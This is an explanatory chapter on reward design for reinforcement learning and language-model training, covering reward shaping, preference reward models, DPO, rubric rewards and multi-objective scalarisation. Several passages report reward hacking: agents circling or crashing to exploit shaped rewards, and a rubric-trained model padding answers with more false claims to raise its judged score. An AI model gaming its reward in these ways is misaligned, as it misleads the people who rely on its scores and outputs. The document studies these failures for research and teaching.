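A more detailed reward could separate good reasoning from bad. Lee and colleagues score a model's answer from 0 to 1 by how closely the order of its reasoning steps matches that of a stronger model. Two right answers can therefore get different scores, although each score is still one number for the whole answer. After 240 training steps, adding this score raised a small model's average on five maths tests from 19.9 to 22.5 with GRPO, but lowered it from 22.3 to 20.8 with PPO, an older algorithm.

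### Which changes to a reward are harmless

Designers often want to adjust a reward without changing which policy is best. They can multiply every reward by the same positive number, because this multiplies every return by that number. In the basic policy gradient, it also makes the steps larger or smaller, but GRPO's division cancels that effect.

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. It does not change the best policy if all episodes have the same length. The same is true if the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, since every return then rises by c/(1 − γ).

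Suppose a taxi loses 1 point for every minute it drives, the trip takes 20 minutes, and γ is 1. If the taxi crashes in the first minute, the episode ends with a further penalty of 25. Arriving scores −20 and crashing scores −26. If the company subtracts another point per minute to encourage speed, arriving scores −40 and crashing scores −27, so the best policy is to crash. If the company instead adds 2 points per minute to the original reward, the taxi gains a point for every minute it stays on the road, so the best policy is never to arrive.

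When a language model receives one reward per answer, adding a constant to every answer's reward does not affect training, because the constant also raises the group mean and cancels out when that mean is subtracted. A bonus for each token, however, would favour long answers.

Designers also add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent that acts at random may never reach a distant goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back. By repeating this, it can collect far more than 100 points. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when they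 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Each move from a state s to a state s′ then earns an extra reward of

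F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each position. Moving forward earns 2 points and moving back loses 4, so a step forward and a step back lose 2 points in total, as they did before the shaping.

To see why this works in general, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode of T moves that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T. The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

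γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every final state has a potential of zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses the condition on final states. Without it, a taxi that crashed near the station could keep the points it had earned for getting close.

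Apart from that condition, the potential can be wildly inaccurate without changing the best policy, so it is reasonable to let a vision-language model estimate it. The potential can still speed up learning, or slow it down if the estimates are poor. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several common algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's return. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, but finding those returns would already solve most of the problem.

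Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a designer knows nothing more about the environment, any added reward that lacks this form may make a worse policy look best. Modern training programs complicate matters because they often reuse old experience and rescale rewards as they go. In the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats whether the guarantee still holds under these conditions as something to check for each method.

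### Where rewards come from today

Much recent training of language models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the checker replaces the reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgements. The checker may compare a final maths answer with a known solution, run tests on code, or check the format of structured data.

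DeepSeek made this approach well known with its reasoning model R1 in 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the first version, R1-Zero, learned from fixed rules that scored accuracy and format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It also tried to reward individual reasoning steps but gave up, partly because it was hard to define a step and judge whether it was correct.

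GRPO can give a small format reward as much weight as a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a correct format earns 0.2. If four answers are all wrong and only one has the right format, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the correctly formatted answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. *C-GRPO* (2026) divides by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, which keeps small differences in reward small when rewards in other groups differ more.

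The same system's checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but any answer with fewer than five tokens or fewer than eight different characters gets −1. A bare "42" would therefore score lower than a long wrong answer, even if 42 were correct. The penalty may be worth having to prevent the model from collapsing into repetitive text, but it makes a reward that is supposed to measure correctness also depend on style.

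One training run can use many reward functions. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-parsing model that learned from about 220,000 examples of different tasks, with a program sending each output to the reward function for its task. The report argues that the model's advantages, which measure how each output's reward compares with a baseline, reflect genuine task quality because every reward is verifiable. However, a verifiable reward can still be a proxy, since unit tests, for instance, cover only the cases somebody thought of.

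Other systems need a language model to make the output checkable. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), an agent plans trips with up to 60 tool calls. A second model converts each plan into structured data, and programs then check it against common sense and the user's constraints. One version of the reward changes during training. For the first two of five passes through the data, the agent gets credit for each part of the plan that satisfies the checks. The reward then becomes coarser, and in the last pass only complete success counts. Partial credit makes all eight plans in a group less likely to score the same. But it isn't potential-based, so it could favour plans that satisfy many checks but fail overall, which is a good reason to end training by rewarding only complete success.

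When no program can check an answer, a language model can judge it instead. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) trains a research agent with two judges. A fast, cheap model scores every answer, and a second model rechecks the answers that the first scored with low confidence. This saves money, but if the first model gives a wrong score with high confidence, the error enters the reward unchecked.

For open-ended work, developers increasingly give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The judge scores each one, and a formula combines the scores into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer, but makes the reward depend heavily on how good the judge is. Even in maths and code, a checker doesn't measure everything developers might want to reward, such as style, consistency and the length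 of the reasoning, or determine how much each should count.

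## Turning human judgements and written rules into one score

Many of the qualities people want from a chatbot, such as tact or good explanations, have no sensor or unit test. People can judge them, but one rater's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Raters usually find it easier to say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. The chatbot then learns, using the methods in the previous section, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

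### Fitting scores to comparisons

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. This is the softmax function from the image classifier, applied to two options.

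A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number in place of token probabilities. Its loss on a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice:

ℓ = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.7, which implies a 62% chance that a rater prefers A. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chooses A and 0.97 if the rater chooses B. Either way, the gradient raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other, and its effect is stronger when the model had given that choice a lower probability. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as still the predominant loss for such models. If raters rank more than two answers, developers can apply the softmax repeatedly, first to the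 choice of the best answer from the full set, then to the choice of the best from the remainder, and so on.

The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the model could add 5 to the score of every answer on one prompt and nothing on another without changing its loss. A score of 3 on one prompt may therefore mean a worse answer than a score of 1 on another. These offsets don't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the mean score of each prompt's group of answers.

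A single ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. The Bradley–Terry model estimates those distances from how often raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is 0.41, and if 99% do, it is 4.60. If everyone does, no finite difference is large enough, so the fit needs a small penalty on large scores to stay finite. But agreement is a poor measure of how much people care. Everyone may prefer the version of an answer without a typo, even if the typo hardly bothers anyone.

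### What a 60–40 split leaves out

Suppose the taxi company asks passengers to compare a brisk driving style with a gentle one, and 60% prefer the brisk style. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.6, so the fitted difference between the two styles' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Suppose brisk driving is worth 1 point to each passenger who prefers it. In one city, the other 40% find it slightly unpleasant and lose 1 point each, so the average passenger gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. In another city, the other 40% have back injuries that brisk driving makes worse, and they lose 10 points each, so the average passenger loses 3.4 points. In both cities 60% of passengers prefer brisk driving, so the fitted difference is the same, 0.41.

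Asking more passengers would not help, because the two cities would still produce the same data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that for every algorithm there are cases in which it cannot recover how the options rank by average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. The missing information, here the state of the passenger's back, is what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model.

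Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This would slightly improve the answers for most users, but some poorer students would never learn how they could afford college.

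Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If raters disagree because of random errors that affect every answer in the same way, the fitted scores still rank the answers by average benefit. This may describe tired raters, but not groups with different needs. It is also not obvious that a reward model should count strong preferences more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters who knew that intensity counted would also have a reason to exaggerate it.

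### Pooled comparisons as an election

With more than two options, fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons works like a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores.

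Suppose the taxi company adds a third driving style, very slow. The 60% who like speed rank brisk first, then gentle, then very slow. The 40% with bad backs rank gentle first, then very slow, then brisk. Brisk wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. Gentle wins 40% of its comparisons with brisk and all of its comparisons with very slow, so its Borda count is 0.7, and the reward model would give it the highest score. Brisk would have won if the company had asked only about brisk and gentle, so adding a style that nobody ranks first has reversed the order of the other two.

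*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of work on learned voting rules, lists among Borda's known weaknesses that it can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head vote. In the taxi example that may be good, because the gentle style is nobody's last choice. It would be bad if the 40% barely minded brisk driving and the 60% were rushing to hospital.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to lie. If the passengers who like speed claimed to prefer the very slow style to the gentle one, the gentle style's count would fall to 0.4, the very slow style's would rise to 0.5, and the brisk style would win with 0.6.

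The analogy with elections has limits. The review cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write an enormous number of answers, and its answers change during training. The reward model also has to estimate scores for answers that no rater has seen. So the Borda theorem describes what the method aims at with ideal data, and a real reward model may not achieve even that.

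Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect of hidden context in a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. The hidden context is the rater's instruction, which is not included in the reward model's input. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

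| Comparisons used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Identified the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The right-hand column covers ordinary prompts, on which the model trained only for harmlessness did no better than chance. In the last two rows, the reward model estimates a distribution of possible scores for each answer, so a helpful but harmful answer gets a wide distribution. Using the average of that distribution made the jailbreak results worse than with an ordinary reward model. Using its lowest percentile cut the failure rate to about half the ordinary model's, but reduced helpfulness by 2 percentage points. The method keeps more information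 about disagreement, but reinforcement learning still receives one number per answer, and somebody has to decide how cautious that number should be. These tests covered only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

Another response is to leave preferences out of training and apply them later, as the taxi company could do with the cost of missing a pedestrian. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, studies this choice for yes-or-no predictions. Under certain conditions, training for accurate probabilities and applying the costs afterwards is at least as good for every possible decision as training with the costs built in, which can blur distinctions that no later step can restore. The conditions can fail for common ways of weighting the classes, and the result can reverse if users find probabilities hard to act on. Gans extends the argument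 to RLHF, where one fixed set of preferences helps when the objective is stable and well chosen but reduces flexibility when different users want different things.

### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the usual objective of RLHF:

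average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

The reference model is normally the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of its answers have changed, and β sets how much that change costs. For any reward r, the policy with the best value of this objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

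where y is an answer, π_ref is the reference model, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. The chatbot's own probabilities can then take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss. If y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

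ℓ = −ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β ln(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)))

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop, but it still lowers a single scalar loss. It also inherits the problem with the 60–40 split, since it fits the same probabilities to the same comparisons.

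The formula for the best policy also shows that a small majority can produce a large difference in behaviour. A fitted difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.41/β). That factor is 1.5 when β is 1, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when β is 0.1, a common setting. If the reference model wrote A and B equally often, the trained chatbot with a β of 0.1 would write A about 98% of the time when choosing between them, although 40% of raters preferred B. RLHF with a perfectly fitted reward model and the same β has the same optimum.

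A reward model can score new answers that the chatbot writes during training, while basic DPO learns only from the pairs already collected. Scoring new answers lets training correct mistakes as they appear, but the chatbot may also learn to write answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Written rules as examples

A developer who knows what went wrong in the college example could write a rule that the model should mention financial aid even if most users find it irrelevant. Developers can turn rules like this into training examples for the model to imitate. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and is then trained on the revised answers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model on examples of reasoning that refer to the company's written policies.

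This kind of training usually lowers the next-token cross-entropy described earlier. The rule shapes the example, and the loss measures how well the model predicts that example. If the revised answer misinterprets the rule, the model lowers its loss by learning the misinterpretation. The loss also doesn't give more weight to the words that matter most for the rule. In a 200-token answer that tells a patient not to combine two drugs, "not" is a single token, but leaving it out would reverse the advice.

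Written rules can also replace human raters. In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model that scores answers, just as human choices would. Developers can read the principles behind the comparisons, unlike the private standards of several hundred raters.

### Rubrics

Written rules can also become rubrics for a model judge, often with a separate rubric for each prompt. For a question about ibuprofen, a rubric might give 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for warning about stomach bleeding and 2 for asking about other medicines. The judge answers yes or no to each item. The reward is the sum of the points earned divided by the total available:

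reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_Kc_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. An answer that gives the dose and asks about other medicines gets 0.7. If it also makes a false claim about children, it still gets 0.7, because no criterion covers that claim. Rubrics can include negative items, which give points for avoiding an error, but only for errors their writers anticipated.

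In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary scalar rewards combine many qualities into one undifferentiated score and cannot express complex requirements, and that models learn to exploit them. They claim that rubrics address all three problems.

The first part of this claim is only partly right. The judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, which helps a person investigate a bad answer. But in the standard method, the training program adds up the verdicts before computing the advantage, so two answers with the same total have the same effect on training even if their strengths differ. The survey describes some newer methods that preserve more of the detail, for example by assigning each criterion to the reasoning step or the tokens that satisfy it.

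As evidence for the second part, Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Gupta and colleagues that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the criteria completely fail to capture. But a rubric is a finite set of criteria, so this is at least as much a limit on rubrics as on scalar rewards. Elsewhere in the survey, Chen and colleagues cite the same work as showing that it is hard to approximate complex rewards with fixed rubrics.

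The third part can be tested by experiment. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies, none of them used in the training, then checked the results.

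With the weak judge, much of the apparent progress was false. The researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied since the last checkpoint. In medicine, the share of these that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, or it inferred a claim that the answer never made.

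A stronger judge did not solve the problem, though. The reference models compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the same model before training. They chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but worsened by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

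This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

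This is good evidence that training can exploit rubrics even when the judge applies them well, but weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers tested one family of fairly old models and ran each configuration once. AI judges also gave the final verdict, and they might undervalue the completeness that some patients want. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a comparable model on overall ratings, so their result does not contradict the experiments in Chen and colleagues' survey in which checklists outperformed ordinary reward models. A rubric can be a better proxy than a reward model and still be exploitable. It is also easier to repair, because the imbalance between the two kinds of criteria could be counted, whereas a reward model's standards are hidden in its parameters.

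Other researchers are working on fixes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The noise averages out over many answers, but if the judge has a bias towards long answers, training can keep raising the score by making them longer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. This makes the rubric harder to exploit, but it still can't penalise an error that none of its criteria cover. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubrics before training.

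Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, try to avoid the fixed sum. They sort the criteria into five groups, such as accuracy and completeness, and train on one group at a time. They compared this with the usual weighted average on four sizes of model, with five runs each, using 4,000 health questions for training and 1,000 for testing. The alternating method scored higher every time. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.788 with the alternating method and 0.762 with the weighted average.

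Lan and colleagues attribute the gain partly to variance. A weighted average of five scores varies less from answer to answer than the individual scores do, so good and mediocre answers look more alike. But they use GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so cancels any uniform shrinkage. The smaller spread alone would therefore not weaken the updates. Each stage still trains the model to raise a single number. The order of the stages affected the final score, so developers have to choose an order instead of weights between the groups.

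Written reasoning can help a model produce a better score. Lee and colleagues trained a model to write its own rubric, assess each answer in words, and then write a score for each. A second network reads this text, and the reward comes from that network's internal state just before each written score. The researchers measured how well the resulting rankings matched the reference rankings on about 4,800 test prompts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This method reached 0.71, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary reward model and 0.59 for a model whose written scores served directly as the reward. On safety prompts, however, the ordinary reward model did better, with 0.93 against 0.85.

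### Can guidance in words replace the number?

In October 2026, OpenAI retired most of the detailed style rules in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. This could look like a move away from metrics altogether.

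However, the Model Spec describes a goal, not a training method. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written about the previous version, calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and says its main audience is people. Different parts of the Spec often require different training techniques. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring new methods for teaching the five values and will share the results later. If these methods use gradient descent, they will still need a loss. All the methods in this section, from imitation to rubrics, turn the Spec's words into a loss.

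A developer can also guide a model without further training by putting a written rule in the prompt, which a capable model will usually follow. But the model learned to understand and follow such rules through training on numerical objectives.

A training score requires answers to some questions that the Spec can leave open. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that the five values frequently conflict. For some conflicts, the Spec sets a strict order of authority, in which OpenAI's firm safety rules override a user's request. A judge can apply that order by giving zero to any answer that breaks such a rule. For grey areas, OpenAI lists considerations to balance and deliberately gives no mechanical formula. A model judge scoring answers in these areas must still give each one a number, so it weighs the considerations according to its own tendencies.

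The new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what people really want. Immediate approval is close to what a rater expresses by choosing between two answers just after reading them. To train for behaviour between the two extremes, OpenAI would need examples or judges that take into account how users would feel after thinking about the consequences, which is much harder to observe than a rater's choice.

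In one case, training on a reward made a written rule less necessary. An earlier version of the Spec advised models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, which OpenAI says its models now learn to do through reinforcement learning. This was possible because a calculation's answer can be checked, and working it out first makes it more likely to be right. Whether a model respects a user's agency can't be checked in a comparable way.

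OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version, may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Clearer wording in the Spec would not reveal this problem. The training score would not reveal it either, because it was correct for every answer it measured.

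## Combining several aims into one number

Rubrics, most chatbot rewards and the taxi company's formula add up several scores and pass only the total to the training program. Researchers use the term scalarisation for any method of turning several measures into one number. Adding is the simplest method, but it can rule out options that the designers would have preferred.

### The Pareto front and the weighted sum

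Suppose the taxi company scores driving policies from 0 to 10 on safety and on speed. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the scores of all such policies form the Pareto front. If the company's current policy is below the front, it can improve one score without lowering the other, but once it reaches the front, it can raise the speed score only by accepting a lower safety score.

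A weighted sum gives each policy the total

w × safety + (1 − w) × speed

where w is a number between 0 and 1. If both weights are above zero, the policy with the highest total is always on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher total still. But some policies on the front may not have the highest total for any choice of weights.

### A policy that no weights choose

Suppose the company can choose between three policies:

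| Policy | Safety | Speed | Weighted sum | Worse of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |

All three policies are Pareto optimal. When the weights add up to 1, the totals of the cautious and fast policies add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The balanced policy's total is always 4, so it is never the highest. Weights with a different sum give the same result, because dividing both weights by their sum doesn't change the order of the totals.

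If the balanced policy scored 6 on both, it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. On a graph of safety against speed, the straight line from the cautious policy to the fast one passes through (5, 5), so (6, 6) lies above the line and (4, 4) lies below it. Weighted sums miss policies on the parts of a front that curve inwards, known as non-convex parts.

Maximising the worse of the two scores selects the balanced policy. But this rule would also rank the balanced policy above one with a safety score of 3.9 and a speed score of 10. The rule requires the two scales to be comparable, since measuring speed in different units could change which score is worse.

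Another option is to toss a coin before each trip and drive either cautiously or fast. The average scores are then 5 and 5, which beats the balanced policy on both. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that randomising between models fills in the inward curves, so that each point on the new front can be reached with some weighted sum. This is a good solution if only averages matter, but a poor one for a passenger who expects every trip to be reasonably safe, because half of the trips have a safety score of 0.

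### Do neural networks have this problem?

The three policies were chosen to make weighted sums fail, so they don't show how often weighted sums fail in practice. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared weighted sums with several algorithms designed to balance conflicting tasks. They trained small networks to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, which on average has the same effect as changing the weights of the two losses. The results of the special algorithms all lay on the front that these weighted sums had already produced.

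A weighted sum did better than the special algorithms with French and Romanian. Romanian had only about 600,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. Weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages at once, while the special algorithms ended up with nearly equal weights. Xin and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found an advantage for such algorithms because those studies had not tuned their weighted sums carefully. In their own tests, results varied six to seven times as much across a coarse search over learning rates as across repeated runs with different random seeds.

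This is good evidence that the special algorithms added little, but weaker evidence that the fronts had no inward curves. Most of the algorithms barely changed their weights during training, so they too may have been unable to find the missing points.

Hu and colleagues prove that such points exist in a simpler network, with two layers and no nonlinear functions between them. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach the best possible result on every task at once. If it has fewer, improving the result on one task can worsen the result on another. They studied networks with a single hidden unit and networks with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both cases, the possible results usually form several curved surfaces, and weighted sums can miss the balanced results where those surfaces meet.

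The researchers tested this on a robotics dataset, using a network with one hidden unit to predict three torques. They tried 100,000 random weightings of the three losses, and nearly all of them produced networks that predicted one or two torques well and the rest poorly. Two algorithms that treat the losses separately found balanced results that none of the weightings had reached.

The two papers do not contradict each other, and Hu and colleagues say they don't aim to refute the earlier findings. Their theorem covers linear networks that are too narrow for their tasks. Xin and colleagues tested ordinary networks, which they also kept small to make the tasks compete. They left open whether their result holds for reinforcement learning.

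For one common form of reinforcement learning, weighted sums can in theory reach the whole front. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) consider training that penalises distance from a reference model, as RLHF does. They assume the policy can set its probabilities freely in every situation. It can then mix behaviours in any proportion, like the taxi that tosses a coin, and the penalty makes the best mixture unique. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so it may not meet this assumption exactly. Even when it does, evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced results. A company that tried w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on might get several nearly identical policies and then a very different one.

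Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights are inadequate for language models because the objectives are non-convex in the model's parameters. But non-convex objectives do not necessarily produce a non-convex Pareto front. In the case Jiang and colleagues study, the objectives are non-convex in the policy's probabilities, yet weighted sums still reach the whole front.

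Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly. Their first method multiplies the total reward by a larger factor whenever the latest version of the model extends the front. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened the answers from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. Differences of this size may be due to chance. The factor is also the same for every answer in a training step, so standard GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the group's standard deviation.

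Their second method shifts weight towards the objectives that currently contribute most to learning. It produced better fronts than three fixed weightings. A thorough search over fixed weights might have closed the gap, as it did in the translation experiments, but that would require training a large model many times.

### Nonlinear combinations

A designer who wants the balanced policy could use a formula between the weighted sum and the worse-score rule. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one based on how far each score falls short of an ideal value. With equal weights and an ideal of 10, it gives a taxi policy the score

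−μ ln(e^((10 − safety)/μ) + e^((10 − speed)/μ))

When μ is close to 0, the larger shortfall determines the result, as in the worse-score rule. When μ is very large, the formula ranks policies like a weighted sum. In the taxi example, the balanced policy ranks first if μ is below about 12, and one of the extremes ranks first if μ is higher. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, found that on strongly non-convex fronts this type of formula was the most robust of those tested. The designer still has to choose μ and the weights, and estimate the ideal scores during training.

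Nonlinear formulas are also harder to estimate from samples. The taxi that tosses a coin averages 5 on both scores, so its worse average is 5. Suppose the training program estimates this from two trips. Half the time, both trips are of the same kind and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is 5, so it averages 2.5, half the true value. With a weighted sum, the estimate would be right on average.

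More trips reduce this bias but take more time. According to *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier policy-gradient method needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to get within ε of the best policy, and correcting for the bias reduces this to roughly 1/ε². With the correction, halving the error takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 16.

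In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried several nonlinear combinations inside the PPO algorithm on control tasks such as simulated walking robots. PPO limits each update by ignoring further gains once an action has become about 20% more likely than before. The researchers first used a formula similar to the one above, but training became unstable when its curve was sharp, and a gentler curve made it behave like a weighted sum. Another version gave more weight to objectives that were close to their worst acceptable value, but it magnified errors in the estimates of those values.

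Ambadkar and colleagues explain that these formulas change the effective weights from one batch to the next, while PPO's limit relies on fixed weights. Their account of the failures is qualitative and concerns formulas applied within the update. Combining the rewards for each answer beforehand is different, because the algorithm then receives an ordinary reward. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) multiplied rewards instead of adding them before applying GRPO. On science questions, multiplying raised one small model's overall score from 41.4 to 44.4, but lowered two others from 63.2 to 54.3 and from 68.7 to 67.6.

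### Keeping the objectives apart for longer

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most work on training language models for several aims combines the rewards into a single number. Other methods postpone this step, but each still requires choosing a trade-off at some stage.

**Jacobian descent** computes a separate gradient for each objective. These gradients form a table called the Jacobian, which a rule called an aggregator turns into one update. Suppose a network has two parameters, and its two losses have gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5), and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the first loss but raises the second.

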